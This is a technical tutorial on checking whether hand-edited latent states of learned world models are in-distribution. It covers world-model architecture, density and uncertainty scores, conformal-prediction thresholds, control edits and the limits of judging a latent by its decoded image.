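# Testing whether an edited world-model latent is in-distribution: density, uncertainty and decoder checks

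## World models, edited latent states and what "in-distribution" can mean

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. Engineers build world models so that a robot or game-playing agent can test actions in simulation before taking them, or practise on simulated experience where real experience is slow or dangerous to collect. Many world models compress each observation into a vector of numbers, called the latent state or latent, and predict the next latent from the current one rather than predicting images.

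Latents are hard to interpret because nobody assigned meanings to their numbers. A common way to find out what they encode is to edit a latent by hand and see how the model's predictions change. If adding a certain vector moves the predicted ball to the left, that vector is probably related to the ball's position. This inference assumes that the edited latent is a realistic state for the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as fundamental and often untested, and reports that ordinary editing methods often move states away from a network's natural distribution.

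We therefore want to check whether an edited latent is "in-distribution", meaning typical of some stated reference set. The phrase covers several different questions, and the same latent can do well on one and badly on another. Knowing the parts of a world model and the order in which they work helps explain why.

### One step of prediction

Suppose a camera looks down on a ball rolling in a square box one unit wide. Four numbers describe the ball, two for its position (x, y) and two for its velocity (v_x, v_y). Suppose the latent consists of exactly these four numbers. Real latents have hundreds of coordinates, with position and velocity spread over many of them, but this toy version can show most of what can go wrong.

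*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides a world model into an encoder, a recurrent update, a dynamics model and a decoder. Suppose a frame shows the ball at x = 0.30. The encoder turns the frame into a latent, but a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the encoder also needs the recurrent state, a running summary of earlier latents and actions. The ball was at x = 0.25 one frame ago, so the encoder outputs (0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0). From this latent and the agent's action, if there is one, the dynamics model predicts the next latent, (0.35, 0.50, 0.05, 0), which the decoder turns into a picture with the ball at x = 0.35.

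Ordinarily, the next camera frame now arrives and the encoder corrects any error. But the dynamics model can also take its own output as its next input, which gives 0.40, then 0.45, and so on with no further frames. This is called a rollout, and researchers call its states "imagined". Because no new frames correct the rollout, if the model gets the bounce off the right-hand wall wrong, the later latents will be wrong too.

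### Memory, prior and posterior in Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their behaviour inside a world model. The architecture of that world model, the recurrent state-space model, goes back to the PlaNet agent of *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which combined a deterministic path with a stochastic one. In the third generation of the agent, DreamerV3, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, a state is a pair: a deterministic memory h and a stochastic part z. Four of the model's equations matter here, with x for the image, a for the action, and "~" for drawing a random sample from a distribution:

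- memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- posterior: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- prior: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- decoder: x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)

The posterior state contains information from the current image. The prior state predicts the posterior without that image. In the box, the prior might place the ball at 0.35 from memory alone, and the posterior might place it at 0.36 once the frame shows that the floor slopes a little.

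Training pulls the two distributions together by penalising the KL divergence between them, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they coincide. DreamerV3 uses one penalty with weight 1 to move the prior towards the posterior, and another with weight 0.1 to move the posterior towards the prior. Neither has any effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Training can therefore leave a gap, so encoded and imagined states overlap but are distributed differently.

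There are far more imagined states than states encoded from real images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) report in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* that the earlier DreamerV2 agent learned its policy (its rule for choosing actions) from 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million inputs from the real games. Each imagined rollout started from a posterior state and ran for 15 steps. Defining "normal" as "encoded from a real image" therefore excludes nearly all the states the policy was learned from.

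Both Dreamer versions train the decoder jointly with the rest of the model, so image reconstruction shapes the latents. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains only an encoder and a predictor, without a decoder. Its prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent and the encoder's latent for the real next frame. On its own, this loss would fall to zero if the encoder mapped every image to the same vector, which would make the latents useless. A second loss term prevents this by pushing the 192-dimensional latents towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal spread in every direction. The method projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of each projection is from a bell curve.

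Researchers have to train a decoder afterwards to see what such a latent depicts. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this on the frozen features of V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder. *LePlanner* (2026) fits one decoder per environment and doesn't use it in the control loop. Because the decoder had no part in forming the latents, a blurred picture may come from the decoder rather than the latent. *LePlanner* notes this limitation for its block-pushing task, where the decoder can locate the block but is too weak for blur to count as evidence about the model.

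### How researchers edit a latent

The simplest edit moves a latent along a direction. To find the direction, the researcher fits a probe, a small regression that predicts a known quantity such as ball position from the latents, and uses the probe's weights. The edited latent is s′ = s + αŵ, where s is the original latent, ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one, and α is the step size. In the toy latent, the direction for horizontal velocity is the third coordinate, so α = 0.02 raises v_x from 0.05 to 0.07.

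A swap copies some coordinates from one state into another, for example the velocity from a recording with a fast ball into a state with a slow one. If the quantity of interest doesn't have its own coordinates, researchers can first learn a change of basis that gives it some. Grant and colleagues write this edit, the interchange intervention, as ŝ = A⁻¹((I − D)A(s_target) + D·A(s_source)), where A is the change of basis, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. A swap can create a new combination even when the value of every coordinate is common. If balls near the left wall always rolled slowly in the training data, a fast ball near the left wall is new, even though both the position and the speed are common.

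The most drastic edit overwrites a whole component. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three world models on three tasks, replacing an activation with the one the same model computes from the real observation. The replacement improved the next eight predictions in all nine model-task combinations, but it requires the real observation in advance. In eight of the nine combinations, even the best of ten editing methods that had to infer the correction fell short of full replacement.

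*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the published experiment closest to the ball in the box. Its simulated world has two discs that move and collide in a bounded arena, and its model has a 192-dimensional recurrent state. An edit starts from a request, such as changing one disc's horizontal velocity by a given amount. A fitted formula converts the request and the discs' current state into four coefficients, which define a vector that the researchers add to the latent once. The model then runs for 12 steps without further edits.

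Liu and Chen compared edited latents with a native counterfactual, the latent that the model forms when it receives the altered observation through its normal update. Velocity edits met the preregistered criteria. Position edits did not, because they failed the controls that separate the requested effect from the effects of random or wrongly aimed edits. Success with one kind of edit therefore doesn't guarantee success with another kind in the same model.

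### A real case: IRIS and DIAMOND

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed and edited world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One model, IRIS, converts each frame into 16 tokens from a codebook of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. The other, DIAMOND, generates frames by diffusion, removing noise from an image in stages.

Zhang fitted linear probes on 10,000 frames per game and scored them by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for (1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average). In Breakout, the probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly from both models, with R² above 0.99. They recovered the ball's position less accurately, with R² of 0.85 horizontally and 0.58 vertically in IRIS, and 0.81 and 0.57 in DIAMOND. In Pong, which has a simpler scene, R² for ball position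 reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. A direction from a probe with an R² of 0.58 is only approximate, and an edit along it will presumably change other things too.

Zhang edited only IRIS and reports results for Breakout. The edit, s′ = s + αŵ, changed the hidden vectors in layer 5 of the transformer. Zhang measured its effect as the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the edit. The divergence increased with the size of the edit, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model makes functional use of these directions.

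The conclusion may well be right, but the correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence for it than it appears. A larger edit should change the prediction more along nearly any direction that affects the later layers, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions of the same length. KL divergence also measures only how much the prediction changed, so the predicted ball may not have moved to where the edit was supposed to put it. Nor does the experiment show that a layer-5 vector edited with α = 40 resembles any vector that IRIS computes in ordinary play. If it does not, part of the large paddle effect could be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Zhang acknowledges that patching along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

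In another experiment, Zhang overwrote whole tokens, one position at a time, with a vector of zeros, the average token vector, or a random codebook entry. Overwriting the token that covers the score and part of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens.

Zhang compared the three replacements using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the cases in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The correlation was 0.93 between zeros and averages and above 0.99 between zeros and random entries. Only the random entry is guaranteed to be a token that IRIS can produce, so the ranking of tokens by importance apparently does not depend much on whether IRIS could produce the replacement. The amount of damage might still depend on it, since a rank correlation ignores amounts. *Compact but Moving*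 (Chen and Liu, 2026) likewise ranks 52 small perturbations of the two-disc model by their effect on the future, without claiming that the sizes of those effects are right.

### When an edit leaves the set of valid codes

In DreamerV2, the stochastic part z consists of 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 classes. It is represented as a vector of 1,024 zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each block of 32. Adding 0.3 times a probe direction to this vector produces fractions and perhaps negative numbers, so the result is no longer a valid code. The midpoint between two different valid codes is also invalid, because it contains halves wherever they differ. The encoder cannot output such vectors, but the later layers will still compute predictions from them, and those predictions may look reasonable.

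Swapping whole blocks keeps the code valid, whereas swapping single digits can leave a block with two ones or none. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem in DreamerV3 and in STORM, a transformer-based model with a similar latent, by editing the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each class. The model then samples a class as usual, so the code is always valid. But validity is weak evidence that a code is in-distribution, because 32 variables with 32 classes each allow more than 10^48 codes, and 50 million training frames can have produced only a tiny fraction of them.

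### Four questions under one name

"Is this latent in-distribution?" can stand for any of the following.

| Question | What the latent is compared with | Family of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does it resemble encoded real states? | Posterior states from real observations | Distance scores, density models, decoding and re-encoding |
| Does it resemble states the model imagines? | Prior states from rollouts | The same distance and density scores, fitted to imagined states |
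| Could it follow from the preceding state? | The predicted distribution over next latents | Probability under the prior, density models of transitions |
| Does the dynamics model predict correctly from it? | A simulator, or failing that the native counterfactual | Rollout error, with ensemble disagreement as a substitute |

Distance scores measure how far a latent lies from the centre of the reference set or from its nearest members. A density model estimates how probable a latent is. A round-trip check decodes the latent to an image, encodes that image again and compares the result with the original latent. This is a better test than inspecting the image, since a bad latent can decode to a plausible image. Ensemble disagreement is the spread between the predictions of several separately trained dynamics models.

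The answers to these questions can differ. If the current latent is replaced with the encoding of a frame from a different recording, the new latent is a real encoded state and should pass any test of resemblance. But if the ball was at x = 0.30 with a velocity of 0.05 and is now at 0.90, the latent cannot have followed from its predecessor. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the edit. An edit that tests what would happen if the ball suddenly rolled faster breaks continuity deliberately. The native counterfactual breaks it too, because the ball in the altered scene changes speed for no reason, so a low transition probability is part of the experiment.

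In a recurrent state-space model, continuity also depends on whether the two parts of the state, the memory h and the latent z, agree with each other. When Yao and colleagues edit DreamerV3, they change z and leave h unchanged. Each part can then be in-distribution on its own even if the pair is not, for example when h carries the history of a slow ball and the edited z encodes a fast one. A test of z alone will miss this conflict.

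Encoded and imagined states can also have different distributions. Suppose the dynamics model lets the ball sink slightly into the wall before it bounces. Latents with x = 1.02 then often appear in its rollouts, though no camera frame encodes to one. An edited latent at x = 1.02 is therefore out-of-distribution relative to encoded states but in-distribution relative to imagined ones.

Resemblance is weakest as a guide to correct prediction. A ball at 0.97 moving right at 0.05 is an ordinary state, but if the model has learned the bounce badly, its prediction from that state is wrong whether or not the latent was edited. An edit may also push a latent far from all reference states along directions that don't affect later computation, leaving the prediction as good as before. Grant and colleagues regard such divergence as harmless for many purposes.

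Testing the latent only at the moment of the edit also gives little information about later steps. In the two-disc model, Chen and Liu found that after a single step only 0.8% to 13.7% of the correction's squared length remained in the four-dimensional subspace where it had been applied. The rest had moved into other directions of the latent, and the correction continued to steer the rollout from there.

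### Uncertainty, and how to grade a test

Outside a simulator, the true future of an edited state is usually unavailable, so researchers use the model's uncertainty instead, which has two components. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. If a bumper in the box kicks the ball left or right at random, more data won't help predict which way it goes next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning. If the recordings never show the ball in the top corner, the model's predictions there are guesswork, and more recordings would improve them.

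Ensemble disagreement is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because models trained on the same data should differ most where that data constrains them least. But several models can make the same wrong prediction. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that rollouts of recurrent state-space models can drift from unfamiliar states back into well-supported regions of the latent space. Disagreement shrinks there, even though the rollout still diverges from the real environment.

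Each of these scores needs to be evaluated before anyone relies on it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose three good latents have distance scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two bad ones have scores of 3 and 5. The bad latent scores higher in five of the six good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends heavily on where the bad cases came from. Almost any sensible score will come close to 1 when the bad latents are pure noise, but a subtle swap of velocities is much harder to detect. The AUROC also doesn't set the threshold above which a researcher should reject an edit.

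## Choosing reference states and setting a threshold

The threshold for rejecting an edited latent usually comes from the scores of normal latents. If normal latents almost never score above 4, an edited latent that scores 9 is suspect. So the researcher first has to decide which latents count as normal. This choice can change whether an edit is rejected, and later calculations won't correct a bad choice.

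### Which states count as normal

The simplest way to choose reference states is to match the point at which the edit happens. If a researcher edits a posterior state, just after a frame has arrived, the natural comparison is with other posterior states. If the edit comes five steps into a rollout, the comparison should be with prior states, preferably ones also five steps in.

Prior states include the model's own mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that overrides a robot's action when the world model predicts a failure or is too uncertain. In one example, the training images never show a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives in, the car jumps to a safe spot elsewhere. If rollouts like this go into the reference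 set, the states after the jump count as normal. Posterior states avoid this problem because each one is inferred using a real frame, but they exclude harmless quirks such as a ball that sinks slightly into the wall before bouncing. Scoring an edit against both sets takes little extra work, and a latent that passes only against the prior states is worth inspecting further.

The choice of reference states also depends on whose behaviour produced them. Suppose the agent has learned to keep the ball in the left half of the box, while the world model's training data include random play that sent the ball everywhere. An edit that puts the ball at x = 0.8 is then unusual for the agent but well covered by the training data. We want states from the agent's own policy to explain what it normally does, and the training data, including random play, to find out whether the dynamics model had enough data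 to predict from a state. Random play alone is a poor reference for most tasks because it seldom reaches their later stages. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever hold a block halfway out of a tower.

Seo and colleagues included both successes and failures in their reference data. For a real robot arm playing Jenga, they collected 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. For a simulated task, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, they used 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories from the task policy. They also tried a version trained only on 1,500 successful demonstrations, which treats every failure as out-of-distribution. The robot failed in 28% of runs with that version and in 20% with the full method. The two versions differ in the amount of data as well as its kind, so this is only weak evidence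 for putting failures in the reference set.

A reference set can also cover many states but few of the actions possible in them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained DreamerV3 models on collision-free drives around an obstacle. The data contained many states near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because only some steering commands avoid a crash. A latent near the obstacle is therefore in-distribution, but the same latent combined with a turn towards the obstacle is not. If the model will be run forward from an edited latent under a chosen action, the reference set should consist of latent-action pairs.

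Another choice is whether to pool reference scores across time steps. Suppose normal scores lie near 1 at the start of an episode and near 3 at the end. An edited latent from the start with a score of 2.5 will pass against the pooled scores, even though no normal latent has a score that high so early. Pooling can also concentrate false alarms on rare but normal events. If the ball hits a wall in 5% of steps and those steps have the highest scores, a pooled threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate may reject every normal bounce and no other normal steps.

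Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard remedy of setting a separate threshold for each group. This is easy to do for time steps because every long enough trajectory supplies one latent per step. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses a variant that averages the scores of normal episodes at each step and adds a margin based on each episode's largest deviation from that average.

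### Why the data must be split

Fitting a score and setting its threshold require different data. For example, if a latent's score is its distance to the nearest latent in a stored set, every stored latent scores zero because it is its own nearest neighbour. A threshold taken from those scores would be zero and would reject every new latent, including in-distribution ones. The problem is milder for density models and ensembles, but they usually fit their training data better than new data from the same source, so a threshold taken from the training data is too low.

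Bates, Candès and colleagues therefore fit the score on one part of the data and calibrate it on the rest (*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, 2021). The calibration recordings should also be kept out of the world model's training data, as they were in Seo and colleagues' work, because the encoder may handle familiar frames better than new ones.

The reference states should be split into fitting and calibration data by trajectory rather than by step. A ball at x = 0.35 is in almost the same state as it was one frame earlier at x = 0.30, so if one frame goes into the fitting data and the other into the calibration data, the calibration frame is hardly new. For the same reason, 100 trajectories of 500 steps do not amount to 50,000 independent samples. If the camera was slightly tilted in one recording, all 500 of its scores may be high.

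This problem also arises in other fields. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, treat groups of observations and repeated measurements as cases where the usual assumptions may fail. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives the example of a medical database with several observations per patient and includes subsampling as one of its remedies. For latents, the simplest version is to draw one random step from each trajectory, so 100 trajectories give 100 scores.

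### From sorted scores to a threshold

Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision with a known error rate. It relies on the data being exchangeable, which informally means that every ordering of the data is equally likely (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Successive steps of a trajectory generally aren't exchangeable, unlike independent draws from one distribution.

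Take n held-out normal scores and the score of one new normal latent, and assume no ties. Since every ordering is equally likely, the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the same probability of being the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Now put the threshold at the k-th smallest held-out score. The new score exceeds it only if its rank among all n + 1 scores is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

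P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

For this to be at most a chosen rate a, k must be at least (1 − a)(n + 1). The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

k = ⌈(1 − a)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The procedure is to sort the n held-out scores and take the one at rank k.

With 99 trajectories, one score from each, and a = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and a new normal score exceeds it with probability 5/100. With 19 trajectories, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. With 18, k is 18.05 rounded up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. Yu and colleagues define the missing score as infinite, so no latent is rejected. In general, a finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/a − 1, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 trajectories.

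The same ranks also give a conformal p-value, which is more informative than "rejected at 5%". For scores where high means unusual, Bates and colleagues add one to the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, then divide by n + 1. If two of 99 calibration scores are that high, the p-value is 3/100.

The false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn, so the rate for any particular set may be higher or lower. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of the share of normal data at or below the threshold, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). With 19 trajectories and a = 0.05, there is a 13.5% chance that the real false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 trajectories, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration points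 enough for most purposes.

### The two-level threshold in UNISafe

Sometimes a researcher wants a threshold for every step of a trajectory rather than for one random step. Seo and colleagues set such a threshold using two quantiles. Their score is an ensemble's disagreement about the next latent.

1. For each of N held-out trajectories, they compute the score at every step and take the (1 − a_trans) quantile. With a_trans = 0.05, this is the value that 95% of the trajectory's steps stay below.
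2. They sort these N values and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − a_cal)(N + 1)⌉.

The trajectories need to be exchangeable with one another, but the steps within them do not. With both rates at 0.05, a new normal trajectory is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of having at least 95% of its steps at or below the threshold. Seo and colleagues used these rates with 500 calibration trajectories for a simulated car and 100 for the block-pulling task, so the thresholds were the 476th and 96th smallest values, respectively. For the real Jenga robot, they had only 30 trajectories and set both rates to 0.10, so the threshold was the 28th smallest value.

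A stricter version would use the maximum score of each trajectory, so that most normal trajectories never exceed the threshold. Seo and colleagues rejected it because the scores are noisy. A few accidental peaks raise the threshold, which lets real out-of-distribution transitions pass.

They also say that any transition above the threshold can reliably be classed as out-of-distribution, which goes further than the guarantee. Up to 5% of normal trajectories may have every step above the threshold, and the other 95% may each have up to 5% of their steps above it. This allows up to 9.75% of normal steps to exceed the threshold, or 19% with the Jenga settings. For a single edited latent, a threshold based on one random step per trajectory is easier to interpret.

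In the car experiment, Seo and colleagues compared the filter's classifications with exact safety values and found that the threshold had a large effect. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 0.94 with the calibrated threshold, 0.90 when the threshold was lowered by 0.3, and 0.71 when it was raised by 0.3. With the raised threshold, the filter accepted more than half of the unsafe states.

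### What the guarantee leaves open

A conformal threshold limits false alarms on normal data but doesn't ensure that bad states exceed it. Random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but they would flag bad latents only as often as good ones. Even a useful score can miss many bad cases. In an example by Angelopoulos and Bates, a classifier for toxic online comments, calibrated to a 10% false-alarm rate, caught 70% of them.

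Yu and colleagues found that their world model responded too weakly to steering near the obstacle, so an untried command produced almost the same predicted latent as a familiar one. As they increased the change in steering, the prediction became less accurate, but the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate over the whole range.

The false-alarm rate holds only while new data resemble the calibration data. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robots that uses world-model latents, lists this among its limitations. A new policy is enough to break the assumption, because it visits different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. To account for this, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy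 Updates* (2025) increases the threshold after each update by a constant times the largest difference between the old and new policies.

Edited latents aren't drawn from the calibration distribution, so the 5% rate doesn't apply to them, and a researcher can't infer that only 5% of good edits will be rejected. Giving more weight to calibration points that are more probable under the new distribution can correct for some shifts, but it can't help where the calibration data have no states. A p-value of 0.03 for an edited latent is best read as meaning that about 3% of normal latents look at least this unusual.

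Scoring many edits against one calibration set makes their p-values dependent, because an unlucky set affects them all. Bates and colleagues show that this can make Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one overall test, exceed its nominal error rate. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%.

### A conformal monitor on Cosmos latents

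Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested such a threshold on a real robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They trained a small world model on the latents of NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network that compresses images. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent. The main score is the average of these standard deviations, and the second is the model's prediction error. For each trajectory, Ward and colleagues smoothed the scores over 50 steps and took the maximum, so each trajectory contributed one number to the calibration.

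The first task, Push-T, is a simulation in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The world model trained on 1,028 normal runs. The test set had 512 normal runs and 2,048 failures, caused by recolouring the block orange or green, halving its friction or removing friction altogether. Uncertainty was generally higher in all four groups of failures than in normal runs.

In the second task, a technician remotely steered a two-armed robot to plug in cables in a data centre. The main failure was a dropped cable. There were 83 normal trajectories for training and validation, 7 for calibration and 7 for testing, plus 9 failures. Ward and colleagues set a = 0.15 and averaged over 32 random splits of the held-out normal trajectories.

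| Score | Normal trajectories accepted | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Density model (normalizing flow) | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Distance to nearest normal latent | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Clustering after dimension reduction | 66.9% | 34.4% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 64.7% | 25.3% |
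| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% |

World-model uncertainty scored highest and used about 570,000 trainable parameters, compared with roughly 10 million for the competing learned methods. With only nine trajectories, its lead of 3.8 percentage points over the density model amounts to about a third of one trajectory, so the order of the top few scores could easily change with more data.

With seven calibration trajectories and a = 0.15, the rank formula gives k = 7, so normal trajectories should pass 7/8 of the time, or 87.5%, whichever score is used. In the column for normal trajectories, the pass rates for several scores are well below that, so the method did not guarantee its 85% target in this experiment. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of normal trajectories. That would explain large differences between splits, but it doesn't obviously explain why the average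 over 32 splits depends so much on the score.

The uncertainty also rose when the robot abandoned an attempt to grab a cable. Such attempts were rare in the training data, but they were not failures.

### Control edits

Since calibration on normal latents can't show how a score reacts to editing, researchers should score some control edits alongside the real one.

One control runs the original latents through the same code with a step size of zero. If the threshold is set so that 5% of reference states exceed it, about 5% of these unedited latents should too. If 40 out of 200 do, the reference set doesn't match the states under study, and a similar rate after the real edit can't be attributed to the edit. Each latent's unedited score also serves as its baseline, because some latents are unusual before editing.

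Another reference state is a latent with a random edit, which adds a vector of the same length as the real edit but in a random direction. If the randomly edited latents pass as easily as unedited ones, the score may be unable to detect disturbances of that size, and a pass for the real edit is weak evidence that the result is in-distribution. If the random edits fail and the real edit passes, the real edit probably follows a direction along which normal latents vary.

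The last control replaces the whole latent, including memory, with a genuine one from a different recording. A score for single latents should accept these swaps about as often as unedited latents, but a score for transitions should reject many of them because they break continuity. If the transition score also rejects the edit being tested, the cause may be a break in continuity rather than an unrealistic latent. Where a simulator can render the altered scene, the native counterfactual matches the edit being tested more closely than any of these controls.

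## Checking a latent through the image decoder

The quickest check on an edited latent is to decode it and look at the picture. If the edit should move a ball to the left, the decoded ball should be further left and the rest of the scene should look unchanged. This check catches gross mistakes, such as an edit with the wrong sign. But a plausible picture is only weak evidence that the latent is in-distribution, because a decoder can produce one from an out-of-distribution latent and can leave out information that the dynamics model uses.

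### When the picture looks wrong

When we decode an edited latent, a broken image is more informative than a good one. Many decoders come from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder maps an image to the mean and spread of a distribution, and the decoder learns to reproduce the image from a latent sampled from that distribution. Training also pulls the latents towards a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The match is never perfect, so some regions that the Gaussian covers don't decode to realistic images. *CoVAE* (2025) describes these regions as prior holes. An edited latent in one of them may decode to a smear or to half of one object merged with half of another.

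New combinations of familiar latent values can also produce bad images. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) tested decoders on combinations that never occurred in training. An ordinary decoder produced bad images even in its best training run. An additive decoder, which draws a separate image from each part of the latent and sums them, produced good images in its best and median runs. So when an edit pairs a familiar ball position with a familiar paddle position for the first time, the quality of the image can depend on the type of decoder.

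### How an unfamiliar latent gives a familiar picture

The decoder is trained to reproduce training images, and nothing in its loss trains it to produce a strange image when the latent is strange. A VAE also adds noise to each latent during training, so its decoder learns to produce much the same image for nearby latents.

Some developers increase this tolerance on purpose. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains decoders on noisy latents so that they can handle the imperfect latents a generative model produces. It scores the images by FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ, so lower is better. The noisy training improved FID for generated images with every encoder tested, in one case from 16.14 to 8.38, but made FID for reconstructions slightly worse. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) explains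 that the noise makes the decoder less sensitive along all latent directions. This helps with generating images but makes it harder to check edits, because the errors we want to find have less effect on the decoded image.

### What the picture leaves out

In the toy latent (x, y, v_x, v_y), a single frame shows only the ball's position. If an edit raises v_x from 0.05 to 2.5, the decoder still draws the same picture, with the ball at x = 0.30, so checking the picture can't reveal the problem. But a dynamics model that adds velocity to position would put the ball at x = 2.80, almost two box widths beyond the right-hand wall. A learned dynamics model has no data at such speeds and might predict something else entirely.

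The decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate, describes this blind spot precisely. As Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, set out, a small latent change Δ alters the picture by a squared distance of about

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ.

In the toy model, the two columns of J for velocity are zero, so the result is zero for any change in velocity. A researcher can compute the same quantity for the dynamics model using the derivatives of the next latent. Looking at pictures won't help to check an edit along a direction that has little effect on the picture but a large effect on the next latent.

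In Liu and Chen's two-disc model, a velocity edit leaves the disc positions unchanged at the moment of the edit and alters only the later trajectory. The model takes numbers rather than images as input, but a drawing of the discs at that moment would look the same with and without the edit.

The decoder also learns from single states, without access to the next action. A decoder trained on the obstacle-driving data of Yu and colleagues could learn to draw the road near the obstacle very well, even though the dynamics model had almost no data on turns towards the obstacle.

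A correct image right after an edit doesn't guarantee correct images later. When Yao and colleagues replaced a STORM activation with its counterpart from the real observation, the model's accuracy on the terrain of the platform game CoinRun rose from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

### Detail that comes from the decoder

A convincing image is especially weak evidence that the latent is in-distribution when the decoder is a powerful image generator, because such a decoder can produce a convincing scene with little information from the latent. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) reports this problem in earlier VAEs for sequences, which generally left the latent unused unless their designers weakened the decoder.

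The clearest demonstration that a realistic picture can be wrong comes from neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan. They translate the scan into the latent features of an image model, and a generator turns the features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two such methods that use text-to-image diffusion models. On a dataset designed to keep training and test images from overlapping, both methods produced realistic pictures that were often wrong. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic image that differed greatly from it. An older, simpler method gave more faithful results.

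Shirakawa's group then destroyed the signal by shuffling the values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain scan) across the test images. They generated five pictures from each shuffled scan and kept the best, as one of the original studies had done. The results were still convincing, even though the shuffled scans contained no information about the images. Zhang, Liang and Zhou's *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures. They propose measuring how much a reconstruction depends on the brain signal by comparing it with such null signals, but they haven't yet validated the measure.

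The researcher can easily run a similar control on latents by shuffling each coordinate independently across a few hundred reference latents and decoding the results. This keeps each coordinate's usual range of values but removes the relations between coordinates. If the decoded pictures still look like normal scenes, a normal-looking picture of an edited latent is very weak evidence that the latent is in-distribution. This control is weaker for models like LeWorldModel, whose training pushes the latents towards an isotropic Gaussian. The coordinates of such a Gaussian are independent, so shuffling them changes little. With any control, the researcher should show the first picture or a random one instead of choosing the best.

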